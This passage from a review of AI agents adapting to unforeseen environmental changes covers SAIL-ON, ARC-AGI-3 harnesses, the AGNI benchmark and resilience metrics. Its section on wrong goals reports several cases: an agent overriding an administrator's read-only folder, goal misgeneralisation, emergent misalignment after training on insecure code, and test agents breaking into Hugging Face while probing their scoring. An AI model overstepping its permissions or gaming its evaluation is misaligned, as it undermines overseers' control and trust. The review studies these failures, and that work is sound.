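| The crafting table is on fire | 8,610 steps, 98% | 167,000 steps, 90% |
| Planks have to be scraped off trees | 6,820 steps, 86% | 68,600 steps, 93% |

RAPid-Learn is faster because it learns only the broken step and uses the planner for the rest. But its selective practice did not always help. In the plank test, a version that explored at random instead needed only about 1,700 steps and succeeded 96% of the time.

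In *NovelGym*, Goel and colleagues later tested the same approach on a 13-step version of the task. It needed 66,000 to 264,000 actions to adapt. A robot taking one action per second would need 18 hours to three days, not counting breakages. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that robots rarely get that much practice.

In their figures for the burning table, the combined method needed about 252,000 steps to adapt, while a network that continued to learn needed 127,000. This contradicts their statement that the combined method adapted faster than continued learning after every change.

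One change in NovelGym made the task easier by adding a chest that contained everything needed to make the pogo stick. The RAPid-Learn agent starts to learn only when a step in its plan fails. Its old plan still worked, so nothing triggered it to learn to use the chest.

### Forty attempts against four

Gamage and colleagues compared programs with people on an altered version of Angry Birds, a game in which players fire birds at pigs with a slingshot. They applied eight changes, one of each SAIL-ON type, to five kinds of physical problem, such as rolling an object into a target. They designed each task so that the old solution no longer worked and no player could avoid the effect of the change.

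The 47 human players had little or no experience of the game. They had four attempts at each changed task, and the table gives their success rate over the last two. The programs had 40 attempts, and the table gives the best program's success rate over the last 20:

| Change | People | Best program |
|---|---|---|
| A pig or block has a new colour | 95% | 80% |
| A fan blows objects sideways | 85% | 73% |
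| An upward air current gets stronger | 78% | 63% |
| Round wooden objects become magnetic | 69% | 75% |
| The slingshot is on the other side | 97% | 0% |
| Gravity is reversed | 92% | 3% |
| The air current pushes down instead of up | 78% | 54% |
| A storm begins after the first bird | 76% | 29% |

These numbers understate the gap, because the learning programs, unlike the people, were also told when the change happened. People correctly detected 96% of the changes, usually on the first altered task. Among the programs that had to detect changes on their own, the best detected 45% and typically took about eight tasks to do so.

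The two worst results occurred because the learning programs aimed with a trajectory calculator that came with the game and assumed normal gravity and a slingshot on the left. The programs could learn to choose a different target, but not to correct the calculator. Under reversed gravity, a program that fired at random did best.

People came to the test with years of experience of fans, magnets and falling objects, so the test does not show that they would learn faster than the programs without that experience. The programs were also small and specialised, so their scores are weak evidence of what current general-purpose models could do.

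### When the home changes

Changes are easy to write into a game, but they may not resemble changes outside games. In *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, Holder, Eaves and colleagues applied the same protocol to sensor data from four real homes, extended with realistic synthetic data. A classifier had to recognise which of 11 activities, such as cooking or sleeping, a resident was doing. Each trial covered 200 days, and the change came between days 30 and 50.

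Their program, OTACON, first builds a statistical model of ordinary days. It then calculates how surprising each new reading x is:

surprise = −log p(x)

A reading with a probability of 1 in 8 has a surprise of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in 64 has a surprise of 6 bits. A resident who cooks at midnight once will raise surprise only briefly, so OTACON looks for a lasting shift. When it finds one, it estimates when the shift began. If the classifier has become less accurate, OTACON discards the data from before the shift and retrains the classifier on the rest.

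The table compares the classifier's accuracy with that of a standard classifier before the change, which counts as 100%:

| Change | Correctly detected | Accuracy in the first 20 days | Accuracy over the whole period after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from a different resident | 90% of trials | 79% | 118% |
| One or more visitors | 91% | 81% | 92% |
| False signs of leaving home | 87% | 91% | 111% |
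| Sensors in one room switched off | 17% | 104% | 105% |

OTACON rarely detected the missing sensors, but their absence did no harm. For every type of change, it raised false alarms in at most 11% of trials, while a standard method that monitors a classifier's errors did so in at least 76%.

OTACON's classifier could score above 100% without improving after a change, because it was more carefully tuned than the standard one and often started ahead. Holder and colleagues also attribute some of the gains to changes that gave it more activity to recognise.

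The recovery depended on outside help, because once OTACON reported a change, the classifier began to receive correct answers for about half of its decisions. In a real home, someone would have to keep telling the system what the resident was doing. The trials are therefore good evidence that OTACON can detect when it needs new training data, but not that it can work out a new situation alone.

### Does an agent need a diagnosis?

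Liu and colleagues argue that an agent has to characterise a novelty before it can respond sensibly. A hotel robot that detects an unfamiliar figure should greet a guest but not a police officer or a dog, and it needs considerable knowledge of the world to tell them apart.

SAIL-ON's results seem to suggest otherwise. Holder and colleagues report that the ability to characterise changes did not significantly improve how well agents adapted to them, and that good performance after a change did not directly depend on detecting it accurately. The Monopoly agent, for example, won 82% of its games while missing most of the changes. People can also adapt to changes they don't notice. In one of the Angry Birds tasks, the stronger air current required only a slightly different aim, and players adapted equally well whether or not they noticed it.

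These findings may conflict less than they appear. In the programme's final phase, agents had to describe changes using the eight types. A player who learns only that a "relation" has changed still does not know what to do, but one who learns that the jail fine is now $23 can use the number immediately. A diagnosis probably helps when it is specific enough to change the plan, and when different causes need different responses, as they do in the hotel.

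### How unforeseen were the changes?

The designers of SAIL-ON's agents did not know which changes the agents would face, but they knew the eight types of change and that a change would last. They could also invent changes for practice, and OTACON's designers used such changes to decide how often it should retrain. The real tests were therefore closer to unknown examples of known types than to events that nobody had conceived.

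RAPid-Learn had an easier test in two ways. Goel and colleagues wrote the changes for their own agent, a practice that SAIL-ON's firewall was meant to prevent. The environment also gave the agent the new objects and actions as separate items, so it did not have to discover that it could place a tap.

In both cases, people had also supplied much of what the agent knew before the change, by writing the Monopoly rules and describing the planner's actions. These rules and descriptions made repairs fast when the change fitted them, as with the jail fine. A robot outside a game would first need an equally accurate model of its surroundings.

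The researchers had reasons to use small worlds. Goel and colleagues chose the pogo-stick task because it requires a long sequence of actions, it can become impossible to complete if the agent wastes materials, and its software made changes easy to add. Small worlds also allow many repeated trials. The outside test of the Monopoly agent involved at least 60,000 games, too many to stage with physical robots.

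More realistic data can also limit what evaluators can test. The smart-home researchers did not introduce any new activities because they had no recordings of them. To test changed physical rules, they needed something that could happen in a house, so they used a drop in temperature that set off motion sensors. In Angry Birds, by contrast, evaluators could reverse gravity.

Holder and colleagues say that hiding the changes makes it difficult for reviewers to verify the results, though they consider it essential. They also accept that the true open-world tasks are the ones nobody has yet considered. No firewall can remove this limit, because evaluators can only hide changes from an agent's designers that they have thought of themselves.

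## General-purpose models in unfamiliar environments

A large language model starts with broad knowledge of games, tools and programs, whereas the Monopoly agent and RAPid-Learn relied on descriptions of a single game. It can also adapt without changing the weights it learned in training. Its *context*, the text it can read while it works, grows with everything it observes and writes, so its next action can depend on what it has just found out. LocoFormer's memory serves the same purpose for a walking robot.

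Suppose a model plays a game it has never seen. It presses a key, and a blue square moves up three cells and stops at a wall. The key might move the square three cells, or it might move it until something blocks it. The model can write down both rules, move the square to a spot with five free cells above it, and press the key again. If the square moves five cells, the first rule is wrong. The Cornell robot that modelled its own body chose its test movements in the same way.

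*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests each guess about a game's rules with a short batch of actions, then records the confirmed rules, the rejected guesses and any useful scripts in files. It can still read these files after the game has produced more text than fits in its context. Running on a single graphics processor without internet access, the agent scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark built to test how AI systems handle unfamiliar environments.

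### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Mike Knoop and the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Each of its games shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and offers up to seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. The foundation tells the model only that it is playing a game and that the goal is to win. The model must work out what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning.

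The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how the designers tried to keep every game new. They used only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also compared games in pairs. If one program could solve both games and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. Most of the games are private, and the 25 public ones are easier.

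The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level it is

level score = (h / a)²

where a is the player's number of actions and h is a human baseline. A player that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. One that needs five times as many gets 4%, and the foundation stops the attempt at that point. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, up to 115% for a level according to the text, although the formula printed with it would allow 132%.

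Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. If a model matches the baseline on level 1, takes twice as many actions on levels 2 and 3, and never finishes level 4, its score for the game is

(1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 25%) / 15 = 15%

The foundation had ten members of the public try each game and set the baseline for each level at roughly the median number of actions among those who finished it. It kept only games that at least two of the ten completed, which is what it means when it says humans can solve 100% of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored only 48% on the public games. A model that scores 100% has therefore matched the typical successful player, which is harder than matching the typical person.

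### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

The foundation reports scores with two kinds of harness, the software that gives a model memory and a way to act. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The other, which the foundation calls a provider adapter, uses the memory features that the model's developer built for it.

| | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
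|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch. The December rows use the results the foundation released on 4 December, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) had already described GPT-6.2 Astra in November as the first model to reach 100%.

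ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, the September model, condensed each game into its own shorthand for objects, positions, rules and planned moves. One note recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction the player faced and that the player was carrying nothing. In a separate test that let Astra run code, it wrote small programs to find routes, handle combat and model the guards' patrols in a maze game. Another program checked Astra's predictions against what it then observed. Thai and colleagues' Monopoly agent made the same kind of check, but Astra had also worked out the rules itself.

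With the provider's harness and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games.

### What the harness contributes

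In July, OpenAI had investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score and found a cause of the gap between the two harnesses. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the foundation had reviewed 160 game runs and attributed the scores of two earlier models, both below 1%, to errors in their reasoning. OpenAI concluded that much of its own model's confusion came from the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still read its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

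OpenAI kept the private reasoning and used *compaction*, which summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. With these two settings changed, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

The foundation's results for GPT-6 Astra show the same effect at every level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
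|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra hardly needs to think longer about each move when it keeps its earlier reasoning. Longer thinking helps a great deal if it loses that reasoning, though, oddly, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little.

The two organisations disagree about which score to use. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings it uses in its own products. The foundation now publishes both scores, but says a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, in which the model must decide what to write down. That harness is itself slightly unfamiliar to OpenAI's models, because it removes their earlier reasoning, which they are trained to have in view. Part of Astra's lower score may reflect how poorly it adapts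 to this change. But anyone who wanted Astra to handle an unfamiliar task would let it keep its earlier reasoning, so the higher score is the better guide to what it can do in a new game.

Harnesses that people design for particular games give a model much more human help than retained reasoning and compaction, which contain nothing specific to games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one public game without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built around a few other public games. On another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues have the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against the record of play, and use it to plan. Their 99% is hard to compare with the foundation's results because it comes from the easier public games, and because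 they reran any game that scored below 80 and kept the better score.

### Worlds that follow fixed rules

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached general intelligence, noting that the benchmark has a "tightly bounded scope and format" and that its games are deterministic and closed-ended. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same state always has the same result, so one failed prediction is enough to reject a rule. A delivery robot's prediction, by contrast, may fail because its rule is wrong or because a wheel slipped.

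The games also help the player in ways the pavement does not: they wait while it thinks, some let it undo a move, and completing a level confirms that it has found the right goal.

In ARC-AGI-3, it is also clear from the start that the rules are unknown. Most of the systems in earlier sections instead had a method that worked and then failed without notice. Such a system first has to detect that its existing assumptions may be wrong.

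### Breaking one assumption

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, test this in agents that do computer tasks by typing commands in a terminal. Suppose an agent usually saves its results in a certain folder. It assumes it can write there, although the instructions never say so. If someone makes the folder read-only, the usual method fails, but the task is still possible.

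Their September 2026 study introduces AGNI, which uses the language model GPT-5.5 to produce such changes automatically:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts a task several times. AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. The model reads the attempts and lists what they took for granted about the computer.
3. It designs a change that breaks one of these assumptions. The change may affect what the agent observes, how it can act, what it may do or how the computer responds.
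4. It builds the changed environment and writes a new solution. AGNI keeps the change only if the old reference solution now fails and the new one works.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task. AGNI keeps it if at least one attempt succeeds, the successful attempts really adapted, and none of the attempts cheated.

Each task then exists in three variants. The *base* variant is the original. The *novel* variant has the same instructions but a changed environment. The *disclosed* variant adds a statement of what has changed, without advice on what to do about it. With P for the share of attempts that succeed,

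adaptation gap = P_base − P_novel

share recovered by disclosure = (P_disclosed − P_novel) / (P_base − P_novel)

The disclosed variant is needed because a changed task may simply be harder. If an agent still fails after reading what has changed, not knowing about the change can't explain the failure.

On one set of 140 task pairs, the results were:

| Model | Base | Novel | Gap in percentage points |
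|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 |

A model's score on the original tasks is a poor predictor of how much its score drops when the tasks change. GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks but scored well below it on the changed ones. The drop also depends on the tasks. GPT-5.5 lost only 9.1 points on a harder set.

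Disclosing the change recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, and between 59% and 82% for individual models. At the average rate, GPT-5.5 would recover from 74.5% to about 91%. Most of the loss therefore comes from having to discover the change and work out what it means, and the rest from the changed task being harder.

The comparison between models is slightly uneven, because AGNI broke assumptions taken from GPT-5.5's solutions and kept tasks based on GPT-5.5's successes. Singh and colleagues checked the first problem and found that the other models ran into the changed component in more than 90% of attempts and rarely succeeded by avoiding it.

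### Noticing is not enough

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised that something was different about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of attempts. But GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% of attempts and revised its strategy in 77.5%, compared with only 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. The weaker models more often retried the method that had just failed, as PLANEX would have done at the painted door. A judge based on GPT-5.5 labelled these stages and may have favoured GPT-5.5's way of writing, but the difference is large and matches the success rates.

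Unlike the broad labels in SAIL-ON, a diagnosis such as "this folder is read-only" is specific enough for a terminal agent to act on.

More reasoning helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on changed tasks rose from 41.5% with low reasoning effort to 61.9% with high effort, but Kimi-2.6 did best with medium effort.

Other tests from 2026 removed tools, altered how tools responded, changed the files in an agent's workspace or disturbed the conditions in which it ran. According to Singh and colleagues, these tests mostly start from types of change their designers chose in advance, while AGNI starts from what a successful attempt relied on. An agent is therefore less likely to pass AGNI simply because a change didn't affect it, which was common in SAIL-ON.

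The best models may now have a much smaller adaptation gap than AGNI's results show. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the study, scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, while GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with the standard harness. But AGNI and ARC-AGI-3 measure different things, and a model that is excellent at learning new rules could still be slow to detect when familiar ones don't apply.

### Practising with broken assumptions

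Singh and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning. They kept the number of training tasks the same and varied how many of them contained changes:

| Training | Base | Novel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| Half ordinary tasks, half changed versions of other tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% |
| Each task in both its ordinary and its changed version | 59.8% | 29.5% |
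| The same, with the model labelling the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% |

Ordinary training made the model better at the tasks but hardly helped it cope with changes to them. Practice with changes more than doubled its success on changed tasks, with almost no loss of performance elsewhere. The labels in the last row, such as "inspect", "diagnose" and "revise", helped further. Extra rewards for using these steps well added little, and one such reward made the model considerably worse.

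On its own, the adaptation gap greatly understates this progress. It fell only from 29.2 points before training to 26.4 after the best training, because both scores rose. The trained model kept 59% of its base score when the environment changed, compared with 20% before training.

The training resembled the test, as it had for the robots that practised losing a joint. The tasks were different, but AGNI had produced the changes in both. AGNI also produced the changes in a second, harder benchmark, where practice with both versions of each task raised success on changed tasks only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

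### Solutions that agents saw and ignored

A change can also make a task easier, like the chest in NovelGym that RAPid-Learn had no reason to use. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (April 2026) found in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* that language-model agents often miss such opportunities too.

They placed complete solutions inside three benchmarks. In two of them, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents handle everyday tasks such as messages and calendars, it was a command whose description said that it "returns the complete solution to this task". The researchers then measured how often agents came across the solution and how often they opened, ran or called it:

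| Benchmark | Saw the solution | Used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% of attempts | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | under 7% |

The AppWorld description appeared in 97.5% of attempts by the model gpt-oss-120b, but the model called the command in 0.5%. Without the command, it would have solved about 40% of the tasks.

Leaving such a file alone could be sensible. A file that offers the answer might be a trap, and an agent that obeys any text it finds is easy to hijack. Using the file might also be cheating. AGNI's designers threw out tasks in which the solver succeeded by exploiting the test, and copying a leaked answer could count as the same kind of exploit.

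The evidence suggests that caution was not why the agents left the solutions unused. Engländer and colleagues had another language model read the agents' reasoning in the attempts where they saw a solution and did not use it. It found no case in which either of the two models they examined suspected a trap. The agent said that it preferred its own approach in at most 4.9% of these attempts. In more than 96% of those on SWE-Bench Verified, the agent never mentioned the solution. More reasoning also led agents to use the solution more often, and gpt-oss-120b's rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 11% to 37%.

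The agents were able to use the solution. When the researchers interrupted gpt-oss-120b at the moment of discovery and asked whether anything it had observed might be relevant, its use of the solution rose from 37% to 53% of attempts. When they told it to look for the file and run it, the rate was 95%.

A model's written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced it, so these results do not completely rule out caution. But a cautious agent should at least notice the file, and could then inspect it without running it, or ask the user. Most of these agents seem to have carried on as if they had seen nothing. The failure is this inattention. A low rate of use would be acceptable if the agents had considered the file and decided against using it. Similarly, if a delivery robot's camera picks up a handwritten sign saying that the entrance has moved, the robot should check the claim before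 acting on it, which requires paying attention to the sign.

An agent's setup makes a difference. Adding a specialised editing tool made agents better at SWE-Bench tasks but less likely to use a solution they had seen, perhaps because they went straight to editing. Training is harder to get right. Engländer and colleagues tried three kinds of training to make agents more attentive, and none worked, including one in which files disappeared and came back during a task. All three taught the model from example runs. Singh and colleagues' training succeeded, possibly because their model learned by trial and error on tasks it could solve only by adapting.

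### The right skills and the wrong goal

All these tests assume that the agent is still trying to do what its designers want. In AGNI's example of the read-only folder, an agent can succeed by restoring its own permission to write. That is a good repair if the restriction is an accident, but if an administrator protected the folder on purpose, it overrides a decision that was not the agent's to make. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may complete a task by acting harmfully or breaking operational limits.

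An agent can also learn the wrong goal during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple platform game. In training, they rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they later moved the coin, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

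This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the agent's skills carry over to the new situation but the goal it pursues is not the intended one. The reward was correct, but in training "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" always earned the same reward, so training did not teach the agent to prefer the first. A detector for unfamiliar inputs might not help, since a level with the coin in the middle contains nothing the agent has not seen before.

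When the researchers put the coin in random places in only 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it significantly less often. This fix is easy once someone has noticed that two goals coincide, but a complex task may have many coinciding goals that nobody notices.

Language models make similar mistakes. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, gave the model Gopher example dialogues in which the model asked for the values of two unknowns and then worked out a sum. When given a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher still asked a question first, for instance what 6 was. In the examples, the model had always asked questions before giving the right answer.

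Later work found a much broader effect. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model gave harmful or hostile answers to a selection of unrelated questions about 20% of the time. The effect disappeared when users in the training examples asked for the flawed code for a security class. Unlike in CoinRun, the training rewarded bad behaviour, but in both cases the model learned something its trainers had not meant to teach and applied it to new situations.

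An agent that adapts well but has the wrong goal can get around obstacles its designers were counting on, where a less adaptable agent would tend to get stuck. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

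## Why the aim has been to return to baseline

*Antifragility for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Mujumdar, Mohalik and Badrinath of Ericsson, criticizes the field for aiming too low. It describes an adaptive system as one that can cope with an unknown situation and "return, at best to its original performance", and calls for systems that use surprises to improve. Whether the criticism is fair depends largely on how researchers measure success.

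Suppose a fleet of delivery robots normally delivers 100 parcels an hour. Then a bridge closes, and even the best possible routes allow only 70. The fleet finds new routes and delivers 65. In another city, a similar fleet also delivers 100 an hour. A new road makes 140 possible, but the robots keep to their old routes and still deliver 100.

| | Best possible | Delivered | Share of baseline | Share of what is attainable |
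|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge closes | 70 | 65 | 65% | 93% |
| New road opens | 140 | 100 | 100% | 71% |

A manager who looks only at the baseline would investigate the first fleet, which is doing nearly everything it can, and leave the second alone, although it is falling 40 parcels an hour short of what it could do.

### How SAIL-ON scored recovery

SAIL-ON's main measure of adaptation also uses earlier performance, but that of a different agent. Holder and colleagues define *novelty reaction performance* as

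NRP = (adaptive agent's score after the change) / (baseline agent's score before the change)

The baseline agent is the strong agent without any mechanism for handling novelty. If it delivered 100 parcels before each change, NRP is 0.65 for the closed bridge and 1 for the new road.

A second measure, *performance task improvement*, compares the two agents after the change:

PTI = A / (A + B)

where A is the adaptive agent's score and B the baseline agent's. If robots that kept to their old routes would deliver 30 parcels after the bridge closed, PTI is 65/95, or 0.68. For the new road it is 0.5, because both agents deliver 100.

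The evaluators calculated NRP and PTI for all the tasks after the change and for the first 10% of them. They also calculated PTI for the last 10%. To assess detection, they measured how often an agent detected the change correctly, how many tasks it needed to do so, and how often it raised a false alarm before the change.

These formulas only partly support the complaint. NRP has no upper limit, and Holder and colleagues say that an agent should ideally exceed its earlier level. Some agents have done so. For example, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' Monopoly agent won 76% of its games before any change and 94% after a group of medium-difficulty changes to values such as rents, though those changes may simply have suited the way it played. Holder and colleagues also define open-world AI by changes that "degrade an agent's performance", which leaves out changes that help.

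Because NRP divides one agent's score by another's, it can hide a large loss. Suppose the baseline agent played as well as the Monopoly agent's three opponents, so that it would win 25% of games against three equal players. The Monopoly agent's win rate fell to 29% after the hardest changes to objects or actions, yet its NRP would have been 1.16, which looks like a full recovery. PTI can mislead in a different way, because an agent that delivers a single parcel gets a perfect PTI of 1 if the baseline agent scores nothing after the change.

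Sources also use the same names for different formulas. DARPA SAIL-ON's *Program Metrics*, the documentation for the programme's software, gives the PTI for the final tasks as a plain ratio, so a value of 1 means the two agents scored equally. In the 2025 article by Holder and colleagues, a PTI of 1 means that the baseline agent scored zero.

### When two measures disagree

In *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, Pinto, Renz and colleagues showed with real agents that comparing scores after a change with the baseline agent's score before it can mislead. They call a change a *bonus* if the best agents can score higher after it than the baseline agent did before it, a *hazard* if they can only score lower, and *neutral* if they can score about the same. Even a perfect agent falls short of the old baseline after a hazard, while an agent may beat that baseline after a bonus without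 adapting.

They tested two agents on 18 changes to Angry Birds, with 50 trials for each change. Both measures in this table are shares, like PTI, so 0.5 means that the agent equalled its comparison:

| | Compared with baseline agents before the change | Compared with baseline agents after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Agent B, after a hazard | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| Agent A, after a bonus | 0.52 | 0.49 |

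Agent B scored nearly three times as much as the baseline agents did in the same changed game, even though its score was only roughly a seventh of the old baseline. Agent A beat the old baseline, though it did slightly worse than agents that were not designed to adapt.

Agent B may have beaten other agents without learning anything, so Pinto and colleagues also compared each agent's last ten levels with its first ten after the change. Agent B's result was 0.50, meaning it did not improve during the trial. It may have adapted immediately, or its ordinary way of playing may have suited the new conditions. To find out which, researchers would have to run the same agent with its adaptation switched off, as Thai and colleagues did with their Monopoly agent.

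### A shortcut through the lava

Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *NovGrid*, proposed four measures that do not use the agent's earlier score. In NovGrid, an agent crosses a small grid with doors, keys and lava to reach a goal. The measures are:

- *Resilience:* the agent's score after the change without any adaptation, minus the score of an agent that moves at random.
- *One-shot adaptive performance:* its score after one more attempt at the task.
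- *Adaptive efficiency:* the number of steps it needs before its performance levels off.
- *Asymptotic adaptive performance:* the level it finally reaches, again compared with random movement.

In one demonstration, a door stopped opening with one key and needed another. An agent that simply kept learning had a resilience of 0.05 and scored 0.22 after one attempt. It levelled off at 0.8 after about 300,000 steps.

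A later version, in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024), brought back the comparison with the past. It defines resilience as the agent's best score before the change minus its score afterwards without adaptation, so a high number is now bad rather than good. If an agent falls from 0.9 to 0.05 and random movement earns nothing, its resilience is 0.05 under the old definition and 0.85 under the new one.

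Balloch also measured adaptive efficiency as the number of steps an agent needs to reach 95% of the maximum performance on the changed task. This comes closer to comparing the agent with what is attainable, but an agent can still score well without finding a new opportunity. In one experiment, Balloch made the lava safe, which opened a shorter route to the goal. DIAYN, an exploration method that did well on this change, needed about 58,000 steps on average. Two other methods, ICM and GIRL, often failed to find the shortcut but averaged only 20,500 steps, with no variation between runs. The old route probably earned so much of the maximum reward that an agent could pass the 95% mark without crossing the lava.

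Agents that recover quickly from a loss may be poor at finding a gain. Balloch compared three agents on both kinds of change. One of them, Dreamer, recovered first when the door needed a different key, but it never found the shortcut. Balloch suggests that agents miss shortcuts because no drop in performance forces them to explore.

### A target built into control theory

Control engineers set a target before anything goes wrong, such as a temperature, a reference model or zero error. If success means no error, the best possible result is a complete return to the target. The loop that IBM proposed for managing computers works the same way, and Mujumdar and colleagues built their system on that loop.

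But a target does not have to be past behaviour, and some controllers have no fixed target at all. Many solar installations vary the voltage of their panels slightly, measure whether the power rises, and keep changing the voltage in whichever direction raises the power. When the light or temperature changes, the controller searches for the new peak, even if it is higher than any before. Engineers call this *extremum-seeking control*. It needs a single measurable quantity worth maximising, so it would be hard to use for an aircraft that must be safe, comfortable and predictable at once. Control theory therefore helps to explain the habit of designing systems to return to a reference, but it also includes methods that do not.

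The word "resilience" carries a similar assumption. The ecologist C. S. Holling distinguished two meanings of it in work published between 1973 and 1996. *Engineering resilience* is how quickly a system returns to its steady state after a disturbance. *Ecological resilience* is how much disturbance a system can absorb before it turns into a different kind of system. One of Holling's examples was the forests of eastern Canada, where outbreaks of an insect called the spruce budworm kill many fir trees. The forest never stays near a steady state, so it has little engineering resilience. But the outbreaks stop the firs from crowding out spruce and birch, and the forest persists.

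A delivery fleet could recover quickly from a small disruption but be unable to handle a larger one. It might recover from one closed road within minutes but stop completely when five close. Another fleet might need a day to recover from one closure but keep working after twenty. Each of SAIL-ON's trials contained one change, so the trials could not measure how much disruption an agent could absorb.

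David Woods distinguished four meanings in 2015:

1. *Rebound:* returning to normal after a disruption.
2. *Robustness:* withstanding a wider range of disturbances.
3. *Graceful extensibility:* stretching to cope when events push a system past its limits, instead of suddenly failing.
4. *Sustained adaptability:* staying able to adapt to further surprises as conditions keep changing.

Only rebound is defined by a return to an earlier state. Woods thought rebound was a poor focus for research, because a system's recovery depends on abilities it had before the disruption. The usual tests of adaptive agents still favour rebound and robustness. In the procedure that Pinto and colleagues describe, the evaluators reset the agent after every trial, so the agent cannot show sustained adaptability.

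### The past is easy to measure

The fleet's manager can look up last month's deliveries, but somebody has to solve the changed routing problem to learn that the new road makes 140 parcels possible, and that was supposed to be the robots' task. Researchers can sometimes avoid this step in simulation, as Li, Ai and colleagues did with their oracle, but nobody can avoid it for a city.

Even in a game, the best attainable score may be unknown. More than 60 agents had entered the Angry Birds competition, but Pinto and colleagues found that none was clearly the best. They used the average of three competition agents as their baseline.

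Earlier performance can also be hard to measure. An agent with a true success rate of 80% will score below 70% or above 90% on a set of 15 tasks about a third of the time. Pinto and colleagues gave their agents only 10 to 20 levels before each change, and needed many trials to average out this noise. An agent that is still learning when the change arrives has no stable baseline. Balloch left out runs in which the agent had not yet mastered the original task.

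There are also practical ways to estimate what is attainable. Balloch trained a simulated walking robot with short thighs and then lengthened them, and also ran the experiment in reverse. In the reverse experiment, an agent learned to walk with long thighs from the start. Its score is a reasonable estimate of what an agent adapting to long thighs could reach. That score may not be the best possible, but it is a better guide than the score of a robot with a different body.

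### Fixed goals and actions

In most experiments, researchers keep the task the same so that they can compare scores before and after an unforeseen change. Balloch and colleagues assume that the agent's mission, the number of its actions and the format of its observations do not change, and they leave changes of goal to later work. Singh and colleagues keep the instructions and the grading program fixed, and define adaptation as "task-consistent recovery". Mujumdar and colleagues' system has much the same limit because it uses a fixed set of actions, some of which the planner cannot use at first.

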